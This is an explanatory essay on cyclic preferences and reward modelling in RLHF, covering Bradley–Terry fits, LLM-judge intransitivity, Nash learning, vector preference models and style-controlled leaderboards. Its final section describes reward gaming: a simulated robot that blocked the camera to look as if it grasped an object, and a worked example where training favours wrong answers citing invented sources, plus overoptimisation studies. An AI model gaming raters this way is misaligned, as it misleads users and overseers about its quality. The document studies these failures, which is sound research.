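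Regenwetter and colleagues dispute even that. They cite a 1985 reanalysis that corrected Tversky's statistics and found only one significant violation. More fundamentally, they object that choices can violate weak stochastic transitivity without any preference being cyclic, as the professor's choices show. They instead tested whether the students' choices could have come from rankings that changed but were each consistent. For the student described above, one set of three win rates added up to 215%, over the limit of 200%, but with 20 judgements per pair, chance could easily explain the excess. Only one of the eight students failed the test.

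They also applied the test to data from more than 20 other studies. Of 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices, four failed significantly, fewer than the five or so expected by chance. This is weak evidence about individuals, because pooling can hide people with cyclic preferences. For example, if 30% of people always chose in the same cycle and the other people's three rates added to 150%, the pooled total would be 195%, which is within the limit.

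Their own experiment is more informative. In it, 18 unscreened participants judged every pair in three sets of gambles 20 times. Two of the 54 tests rejected the consistent-rankings model, again about what chance would produce, but both rejections were highly significant and came from the same person. That person's choices contained 29 cycles in one set and 46 in the other, out of a possible 100. Another participant's choices contained 49 cycles in one set yet fitted the model perfectly, so counting cycles would have identified the wrong person.

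Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are consistent. One of Tversky's students said he chose by payoff when the probabilities were close and by probability when they were far apart. This is the switching rule, yet his choices passed the test. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a model with cyclic preferences might also fit the data, but argue that their simpler model makes it unnecessary.

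Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) describe the field as lacking consensus, largely because true violations of transitivity are hard to tell from random errors. The argument has continued in papers such as Pogrebna and Butler's *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018) and *Violations of transitive preference* by Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024). The disagreement has limited importance for a developer, because switching criteria within a session and changing rankings between sessions can produce the same win rates, and the reward model is trained only on those.

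### What fitted scores do to a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time, and a developer fits Bradley–Terry scores to an equal number of comparisons for each pair. Each response wins half its comparisons, so all three scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair instead of 67%. The developer might not notice the error, because the average log loss is 0.69 per comparison and predicting the true rates would only reduce it to 0.64.

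The scores are no longer equal if some pairs appear more often than others. With 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C and only 10 of C with A, the expected numbers of wins are 70 for A, 100 for B and 40 for C. B has the most wins because it appears in the most comparisons. The best fit puts A 0.52 above B and B 0.52 above C:

| Pair | True rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 67% | 63% |
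| B beats C | 67% | 63% |
| C beats A | 67% | 26% |

A comes first, about 180 Elo points above C, even though two-thirds of raters prefer C to A. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favour A. If A and B were the rarely compared pair, B would come first, and if B and C were, C would come first. The raters' preferences would be the same in all three cases, so the order depends entirely on which pair the developer compared least.

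A model that could represent the cycle would avoid this error, but it would be harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can represent intransitive preferences. Concavity ensures that a procedure that keeps improving the fit can't get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Methods that allow cycles either give up that guarantee or stop assigning each response a single score.

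### Cycles in LLM judges

The best measurements of cycles in judgements of AI responses come from LLM judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied the AlpacaEval benchmark in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of a fixed baseline model. If the judge's preferences are cyclic, the ranking depends on the baseline. In the cycle above, C ranks first when A is the baseline, A ranks first when B is, and B ranks first when C is.

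Xu and colleagues had two OpenAI models from 2023 compare responses from sets of three models. They averaged each verdict over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23% whatever the gap, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell the responses apart and fell back on biases such as favouring the response in a particular position. Both judges are obsolete, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current models, but they suggest that a high rate of intransitivity may come from a weak judge rather than from cyclic values. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that rewording the judge's prompt helped little, citing a test of six prompts.

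The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. No three of the 20 models formed a cycle, though a few trios did when the researchers ran each comparison only once in a random order. Changing the baseline still reordered some models. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Bradley–Terry scores can therefore summarize preferences well when cycles are few and weak and the comparisons are spread evenly.

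### Several orderings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that language models choose inconsistently because a model behaves as if it held several consistent orderings and drew one each time it answered. This explanation resembles the story of the professor. It is at least plausible, since a model's training text comes from millions of people with incompatible values.

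Seven open-weight models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders. On the car question, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

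Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ordering with random noise could explain the choices, without assuming a particular curve between score gaps and win rates. It couldn't, even when they held the wording and order fixed. But the test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which can occur without a cycle. The earlier example of the misspelled copy would also fail the test, though it contains no cycle.

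They then fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own chance of answering at random. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. The number of orderings, counted so that rare ones add little, varied widely. On the car question it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human data. The highest figures are doubtful because in simulations the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

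The mixture describes the choices well, but it doesn't establish what causes them. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture needed only one ordering. The test had rejected a single ordering with random noise in those eight as well, so something other than a mixture must explain their violations. On a factual task, comparing the populations of US cities, OLMo 3 7B needed 4.9 orderings, and conflicting values can hardly be the reason. A model that sometimes relies on a city's fame and sometimes on a remembered figure might produce the same result.

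### A theorem about many responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They require very little of a reward model. It only has to give the higher score to whichever response the majority prefers, and if there are no ties, it can do this exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. They then suppose that at least three raters each rank n responses and that the rankings are independent random draws. The probability of at least one cycle is at least

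1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This approaches 100% exponentially fast as n increases, and Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

However, chance alone can easily produce at least one cycle when there are many responses. If three raters rank three responses completely at random, their majorities form a cycle only when the rankings match Condorcet's example or its mirror image, which has a 1 in 18 chance of happening. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so we should expect cycles in six or seven sets and none in the other 113 or so.

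The theorem also depends on how the rankings arise. In one version, every ranking is equally likely, so the population is evenly divided on every pair. Cycles then persist however many raters there are, because chance still decides which option wins each pair. But the majorities become very narrow. With 1,001 raters, a typical majority is about 51%, so ignoring it does little harm.

In the more general version, responses can differ in strength within fixed limits, and each ranking follows the Plackett–Luce formula, which reduces to Bradley–Terry for any single pair. The population therefore has no cycles, and one set of scores predicts every win rate exactly. The cycles that the theorem guarantees appear in the majority votes of a small panel of raters, which sometimes differ from the population's by chance. For three responses with strengths of 9, 3 and 1, a panel of three raters produces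 a cycle 0.8% of the time, and larger panels do so less often. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in this version depend on the number of raters. The result shows that scores can't reproduce every verdict of a small panel on a long list of responses, but it doesn't show that they can't represent what people want.

In a separate simulation in the same paper, about 6% of all the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses produced a majority cycle. The simulation treated every division as equally likely, but real opinions are usually more structured.

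Majority preferences can't form a cycle if raters disagree only about one quality, such as length, and each likes a response less the further it is from their ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked. With them, no rater ranks a medium-length response below both a short and a long one, whereas in Condorcet's example every response is someone's last choice. Cycles can still occur when raters disagree about several qualities at once.

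Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (*Beyond Arrow*, 2026) looked for cycles in a benchmark by treating measurements of language models, such as accuracy, speed and brevity, as voters. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects, after searching many combinations of models and measurements. But in about 41% of the settings they tested, the measurements were single-peaked on every subject, which rules out such cycles. These are conflicts between measurements rather than people, but a rater weighing accuracy against brevity faces a similar conflict.

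### The missing measurements

There appears to be no published measurement of how often people's choices between language-model responses form cycles. The usual ways of collecting data would miss any cycles, because most responses appear in only one comparison and a single rater's ranking can't contain a cycle.

Researchers have built some cyclic datasets artificially. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took responses that already had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then varied which quality decided each pair so that the winners formed a cycle. Researchers can use the resulting sets of 216 to 363 examples to test whether a model can represent cycles, but not to estimate how often people would choose that way when asked which response is better overall.

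*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes using cycles to check the consistency of people who judge texts, but reports no results from real raters. The check takes less work than asking the same question twice, and raters can't pass it by remembering their earlier answers. It needs a correction for chance, since random choices among three texts are transitive 75% of the time. A rater whose forced choices are transitive in 90% of sets of three would score 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most preference data for chatbots comes from broad questions about overall quality, but Amidei warns that the method is better suited to narrow ones, such as which sentence is more grammatical. When the question is broad, a rater may reasonably judge different pairs on different aspects.

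We can still estimate how many cycles ordinary mistakes would cause. If a rater has a consistent ranking but makes an error on a share e of pairs, a share e × (1 − e) of sets of three responses will contain a cycle. At the 11% error rate that earlier explained why raters might repeat only 80% of their choices, that is about 10% of sets. So a study that found cycles in 10% of sets would not show that anyone's preferences were cyclic. To show that, researchers would have to ask a rater about the same sets several times and find that the rater usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

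## Choosing outputs without a single score

Some researchers want to train language models without giving each response a score. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human preferences contain cycles.
2. No single score per response can represent a cycle.
3. Training should respect the preferences people express between pairs of responses.
4. Training should therefore stop reducing those preferences to a single score.

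Cycles in human preferences may be rare, but nobody appears to have measured how often people's choices between language-model responses form them. Pooling choices from several raters can create a cycle even when each rater is consistent, as in Condorcet's example. In that case, a chatbot that adapts to each user avoids the cycle, because no individual user has cyclic preferences.

No score can represent a cycle of preferences. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, state that if someone can compare any two responses and their preferences are transitive, a reward function can reproduce their order. But a score that misrepresents a cycle can still select the best response. Suppose raters prefer response W to each of A, B and C, which form a cycle among themselves. The score only has to rank W first, and the order of the other three hardly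 matters. The problem is serious only when the best responses form the cycle.

When pairwise preferences form a cycle, a developer cannot respect all of them. Whatever the chatbot writes, most raters would prefer something else. Following majorities also has a drawback when there is no cycle, because a majority that barely cares can outvote a minority that cares a great deal. If a cycle comes from careless raters, the developer should correct it rather than teach it to the model.

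Even someone who accepts all three premises can keep using scores. A developer could fit one score for accuracy and another for clarity, fit one for each group of raters, or change the data used to fit the score. Giving up scores can also take a lot of compute, because a model that takes two responses at a time has to compare every pair. The case for the alternatives therefore depends on whether they select better responses in practice.

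### From the Condorcet winner to a lottery

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response in pairwise comparison. If one exists, it is the obvious choice for anyone who wants to follow majorities, but fitted scores can rank another response above it. In the earlier example, 60 raters ranked three responses A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A. B got the highest score, although A was the Condorcet winner.

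Copeland's rule ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats by a majority. In that example A beats two, B beats one and C beats none. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it always comes first. The rule also gives a ranking when there is no Condorcet winner, but it can produce ties. It also counts a 51% win the same as a 99% win.

Suppose raters prefer response A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 80% of the time. No response is a Condorcet winner, and under Copeland's rule all three tie with one win each. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of each comparison are the same for B and C, and 70 Elo points lower for A. If the chatbot always gives the same response, raters will prefer one of the others to it more than half the time. If it chooses among the three at random in the right proportions, raters won't prefer any single response to its choice more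 than half the time on average.

To find these proportions, consider how the chatbot does against each rival. Against B, it finishes 10 percentage points above an even split when it plays A and 20 below when it plays C, so it breaks even if it plays A twice as often as C. Against A, it finishes 30 points above when it plays C and 10 below when it plays B, so it needs to play B three times as often as C. It should therefore play A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. This also works against C:

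1/3 × 20% + 1/2 × 70% + 1/6 × 50% = 50%

Suppose two players each choose a response and a rater picks the better one. The players choose at random, in set proportions, and they are in a Nash equilibrium when neither can gain by changing their proportions. Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. At least one always exists, because both players have the same options. If there is a Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every other in pairwise comparisons, both players choose it every time.

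C appears least often, even though it has the most lopsided win. In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, and the margin between A and B is the smallest.

### Whether a random response serves the user

The guarantee covers an average over many draws, but a user gets one response. Random choice does little harm when all the options are good. The tenant with the missing deposit could reasonably send a firm letter, make a friendly call or contact a free legal advice service. If users disagree about which is best, a lottery gives each group its favourite some of the time, while a fixed answer always disappoints the same people. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so many users already get different answers when they ask the same question twice.

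A lottery is harder to defend when the responses contradict each other. If one response advises taking a medicine with food and another advises taking it on an empty stomach, the chatbot shouldn't alternate between them, whatever the win rates. If the cycle comes from a rater who weighs accuracy against clarity, as in the earlier example, the lottery will sometimes choose a response with two factual errors when an error-free one is available. And if the cycle comes from users with different values, a lottery ignores which user is asking, whereas the chatbot could ask what the user wants or mention all three options.

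### Nash learning and self-play

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed training language models towards this kind of solution in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They first trained a preference model, which takes two responses to the same prompt and predicts how often raters would prefer the first. They then trained a policy to do as well as possible against the opponent that does best against it, with a penalty that keeps both close to the starting model. They applied the method to summarising text, a task that wasn't designed to produce cyclic preferences.

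The penalty can affect the solution more than the cycle does. Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often. With win rates as the reward and a penalty strength of 1, the solution is 31% A, 35% B and 34% C, so training hardly changes the policy. As the penalty weakens, the solution approaches 1/3 A, 1/2 B and 1/6 C.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the Nash solution can give more varied responses than training on a reward. Whether it does depends on the preferences. If response A beats its only rival 51% of the time and there is no penalty, the Nash solution always gives A, as a policy that maximised a score would.

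Both players in this game have the same options and the same goal, so one policy can play both sides. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses this symmetry in a method called self-play preference optimisation. The policy attempts a task several times, and the reward for each attempt is its win rate against the others. The researchers report more efficient learning than with a reward model on simulated control tasks, but such tasks provide little evidence about cycles in what people want from text.

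Some versions of self-play for language models work in rounds. Each round multiplies a response's probability by e^(η × win rate), where η sets the step size and the win rate is measured against the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If A, B and C start out equally likely, A wins 43% of the time and the others win 53%, so A becomes rarer. C then has fewer chances to beat A, so B pulls ahead. Once B is common enough, A recovers because it beats B. The policy tends to circle the Nash solution rather than settle on it.

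The usual proofs that self-play works therefore apply to the average of the policies from all rounds. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The language-model experiments described below ran only three rounds and tested the policy from each round, not the average.

### Responses as vectors

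A preference model that reads two responses together can represent a cycle, but its prediction may change if the responses swap places. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* avoids this with a general preference model, which gives each response a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and B has b₁ and b₂. The log-odds that raters prefer A to B are

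a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁

Swapping A and B only reverses the sign, so their order can't affect the prediction. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Other numbers can produce a cycle. If A is (1, 0), B is (−0.61, 0.41) and C is (0, −1.39), the log-odds are 0.41 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 1.39 for C over A, which match the example's 60%, 70% and 80%. Two numbers per response are enough for any three responses, though larger sets may need more. The network still reads each response only once.

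The researchers first tested the model on the small cyclic datasets described earlier, which they had built from an AI model's ratings. The vector model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry got 50% to 63% right. In a cycle of three, a single score can get at most two of the three pairs right, or 67%. Bradley–Terry came close to that limit on three of the four datasets, although the paper's abstract compares its performance to random guessing. The test comparisons came from the same datasets as the training comparisons, so the result shows that vectors can represent a cycle but doesn't show that they can detect one in new data.

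The second test was RewardBench, whose labels identify the better response and which was not designed to include cycles. With Gemma-2B as the base, the vector model scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry scored 74.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vector model scored 91.9% and Bradley–Terry scored 90.6%.

The large gain for Gemma-2B seems to come mostly from a weak baseline. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model themselves in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. With Gemma-2B, Bradley–Terry scored 79.8% and the best vector model scored 81.0%, which reduces the lead from 7.4 percentage points to 1.2. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lead was 0.7 points.

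In the last test, the researchers used each preference model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval. Again, the researchers had not built cycles into the test. Chatbots trained with the vector model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 points, but they also wrote longer responses. After a correction for length, they did worse in 10 of the 12.

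Some of these chatbots learned to maximise the average log-odds of winning instead of the win rate. This makes a 99% win count about 11 times as much as a 60% win, rather than five times. It also changes the solution slightly. In the example, the probabilities for A, B and C become 32%, 53% and 15%.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang and colleagues point out that two numbers per response can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. If we draw each pair of numbers as an arrow from a central point, a response beats only those whose arrows lie within a half-turn on one side of its own. The arrows in a cycle point all the way round, so no single arrow can beat them all. Using more numbers per response helps, but no fixed quantity is enough for every cycle.

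Their model therefore adds an ordinary score to the vector. The score represents the transitive part of the preferences, meaning the part that a ranking can explain, and the vector represents the cyclic part. The mathematics behind this comes from game theory. A response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting zero against itself, and the cyclic part is whatever the scores leave unexplained. In the example, A scores −0.33, B scores 0.15 and C scores 0.18:

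| Pair | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| C over A | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The scores alone would predict that B beats A and C beats B, so the cyclic part reverses two of the three results. But the cyclic part measures any departure from the Bradley–Terry model, so it can be nonzero even when the preferences contain no cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time, the ranking is consistent and the cyclic part is still 0.37.

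Huang and colleagues first tested the combined model on artificial data, again built from UltraFeedback's AI ratings. Each prompt had three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. The models first learned to recognise the best response, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The combined model learned faster than the vector model and ended up more accurate. This test had no Bradley–Terry baseline, but a single score could get at most five of each prompt's six pairs right, or 83%.

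The gains were much smaller without built-in cycles. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of the benchmark, the combined model scored 57.6% with Gemma-2B, and Bradley–Terry scored 55.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 71.0% and 70.1%. When Huang and colleagues removed parts of the combined model to see whether they were needed, one version's score rose by 0.6 points, which suggests that the 0.9-point gain with Llama could easily be chance.

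They also trained a Llama chatbot for three rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, the chatbot's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.8% with the combined model and 40.1% with Bradley–Terry. With models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 41.9% and 40.6%. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88% of 500 pairs.

The cyclic part probably did not cause most of this gain. In round t, the training method multiplies the transitive part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and only 42% of its full weight in the third. After the first round, the Gemma-based combined model already led Bradley–Terry by 3.0 points, out of an eventual 4.7. In the Llama-based experiment, emphasising the cyclic part early reduced the final win rate from 41.9% to 38.7%, while giving both parts full weight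 throughout produced 40.6%. The vectors had also absorbed some of the ranking, so the part labelled cyclic was not purely cyclic.

### A Markov chain and a method for fixed lists

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, consider Nash learning too pessimistic, because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. They propose improving a response step by step instead. From the current response x, the method moves to response y with probability proportional to

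q(y) × e^(U(x, y))

where q(y) is the starting model's probability of writing y, and U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. Repeating this gives a Markov chain, which is a sequence where each item depends only on the one before. The trained policy should write each response as often as it appears in the chain in the long run.

If U is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, U is the score of y minus the score of x. The score of x scales the weight of every candidate by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the draw. One step then gives exactly the target distribution of ordinary RLHF. Cycles make the next response depend on the current one, so the chain needs more steps to converge.

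The table below applies three methods to the same example, assuming that the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, that the log-odds measure preference and that the penalty strength is 1:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with average log-odds as the reward | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| Markov chain | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Nash solution with the same penalty | 25% | 41% | 34% |

Koriyama and Liang prove that the Markov chain and the penalised Nash solution give nearly the same result when the cyclic part is small. They also prove that both methods start close to ordinary RLHF and correct for cycles mostly in the second step. In the example, the chain reaches 26%, 40% and 34% after two steps, even though the cyclic part is large. A developer could therefore save computing time by stopping early. These results are mathematical and involve no human or AI judges, so they don't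 show whether people would prefer the chain's responses to those of a model trained on Bradley–Terry scores.

In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) address the different problem of estimating win rates for a fixed list of competitors. They estimate separate log-odds for every pair, which allows cycles, but limit the complexity of the whole table of log-odds by limiting its nuclear norm. This norm stays small when a few patterns explain most of the results. In a game, one pattern might be overall skill and another might be how well a strategy does against particular opponents. Any table that fits best locally also fits best overall, which many models of cycles don't guarantee.

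The method works even when most pairs have never been compared, as long as enough comparisons link the competitors. Lee and Chen prove an upper limit on the average squared error in the estimated win rates. Comparing four times as many pairs halves this limit, and they prove that in general no method can improve on that rate.

Their data were match results from professional tennis and the video game StarCraft II, so no rater had to judge the outcomes. They report better predictions than Bradley–Terry when results were intransitive and similar performance when a ranking mostly held. In their best model of StarCraft, more than 70% of sets of three players violated stochastic transitivity. Their definition is strict, and a set can violate it without forming a cycle, so the share of cycles could be lower.

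The method could suit a leaderboard, where the same models are compared many times. It can't replace a reward model, because it only estimates win rates for competitors already on the list.

### A defence of the single score

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if its scores can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. They answer that training data usually contain at most one rater's judgement of each pair. Each recorded win rate is then either 0% or 100%, so a response's wins equal the number of rivals it beats. If every pair is compared once, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by that number, which is Copeland's rule. Any response that beat all its rivals therefore comes first, even if the others form a cycle.

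A response that wins every recorded comparison may not be the one that a majority prefers to each alternative. Suppose 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, and we pick a rater at random to judge each pair. A beats both rivals 36% of the time, B beats both 40% of the time, and the three verdicts form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, since a majority prefers it to each rival, yet it is less likely than B to win both its comparisons. Its chance of winning every comparison falls further as more responses are added. A response that 60% of raters prefer to each of nine rivals has only a 1% chance of winning nine independent comparisons.

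The defence also means little for datasets with only two responses per prompt, because whichever response wins the only comparison is automatically the recorded Condorcet winner. It is harder to say how the reward model will score responses that no rater has compared, since it has to generalise from other prompts. If many prompts offer a choice between a firm reply and a friendly one, and 60% of raters pick the firm reply, the model learns a win rate close to 60%. Each verdict is all-or-nothing, but the model in effect averages them, which can bring back the Borda-like ranking that the defence was meant to rule out.

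When several raters have judged each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their votes with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This makes RLHF follow Copeland's rule, so it ranks any Condorcet winner first while keeping one score per response. In the example with 60 and 40 raters, A moves from second place to first, even though 40 raters rank it last. In the cycle with win rates of 60%, 70% and 80%, each response gets one win, so all three scores are equal and still don't determine which to choose.

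Xiao and colleagues also argue that a language model should be judged by how often it gives each response, not only by which one it ranks first. They show that RLHF can preserve the ratios between people's preferences when a single score fits those preferences, but fails a test of fairness to different groups when no single score fits.

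## Responses that win comparisons without being better

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained on human comparisons to grasp an object. Instead, the robot put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. This fooled the people comparing the clips, so training reinforced this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

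The robot tried many movements, and training kept the ones that looked like grasping on video. The robot didn't need to know that anyone was watching for this to happen. Training on comparisons favours whatever makes raters pick a response, which may not be what makes the response better. Gaming means winning comparisons by any means other than being the better response, and it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

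Random error mostly averages out as comparisons accumulate. Gaming doesn't, because the mistakes keep favouring the same kind of response, and the problem grows as training continues. Suppose a chatbot answers factual questions in three ways. A bare correct answer is worth 1 to the user, a correct answer with an explanation is worth 2, and a wrong answer with an invented source is worth 0. Raters rarely look up sources, so the reward model scores the three kinds 1, 2 and 3. At first the chatbot invents a source only 1% of the time. The formula for penalised training, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β), then gives:

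| Penalty strength β | Bare answer | Explained answer | Invented source | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 30% | 1% | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 44% | 52% | 5% | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 1.96 | 1.48 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 35% | 64% | 2.62 | 0.71 |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces bare answers with explained ones. With a weaker penalty, answers that cite invented sources become dominant. The average score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the score would think the model was steadily improving.

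### Fooled raters and misread raters

The invented source fools the rater, but a reward model can also learn the wrong criterion from a rater's correct choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the rater always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly using colour alone, and may then score a small red box above a large blue one.

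More comparisons can correct the reward model if they separate size from colour, for example by pairing a large blue box with a small red one. Having raters compare the policy's latest responses also helps, because training tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and raters can reject them.

More comparisons don't help when the raters are mistaken. If 73% of hurried raters prefer the answer with the invented source, collecting 10,000 more of their judgements will only measure that 73% more precisely. To correct the mistake, raters need information they didn't have.

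A developer can find out whether the reward model or the raters are at fault by showing raters the responses that the model scores highest. If raters dislike them, as they did with Stiennon and colleagues' heavily optimised summaries, the reward model is at fault. The raters are at fault if they like the responses but a careful expert doesn't.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Measuring this pattern precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022; this is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the Gao of the noise experiments) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs, always picking the response it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised against them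 using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. It depended on how far the responses had moved from the starting model. With d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and c and k for constants that differ between the two methods, the curves were

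best-of-n: true gain = d × (c − k × d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (c − k × log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = c/(2k), where the gain is c²/(4k). Halving k would double both that distance and the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. More comparisons than that gave higher true scores and less overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times didn't. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result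 may depend on their settings. A developer still needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop training.

Ordinary random error can't easily explain the fall in true score. Suppose the measured score is the true score plus an independent error, and the true score and error follow bell curves of equal width. Responses that measure 4 points above average then have true scores about 2 points above average, so a higher measured score still means a higher expected true score. For the true score to fall, the errors must be less regular than assumed here, or something must raise the measured score while making responses worse.

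The experiment used a model in place of human raters, so it shows only what happens when a reward model wrongly predicts a rater's choices. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted results from methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

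Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied the question again with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest true gain kept growing with the number of comparisons, but very slowly, roughly as the square root of its logarithm.

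In their theory, this is because a set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, and even perfect knowledge of those responses only lets a developer pick the best one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 responses is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. Under the same theory, the distance from the starting model, measured by the divergence itself, should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and going further risks overoptimisation.

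The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest model, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The growth was also slow when a third of the labels were wrong. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses a model had already written. They didn't train a policy or use human judgements.

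### Length and formatting

Long answers with headings and bullet points can win votes on a leaderboard even when their content is no better. To adjust for this, LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley–Terry model. As Arena, the leaderboard's current name, explains, each feature of style gets a score of its own, just as each model does. In simplified form,

log-odds that A wins = a − b + w × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

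with similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which is a lead of 70 Elo points, and its answers are usually 200 words longer. If the votes as a whole suggest that 200 extra words add 0.3 to the log-odds, A's lead falls to 18 points, equivalent to a 53% win rate. With the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts in 2024, and Llama-3.1-405B climbed to third.

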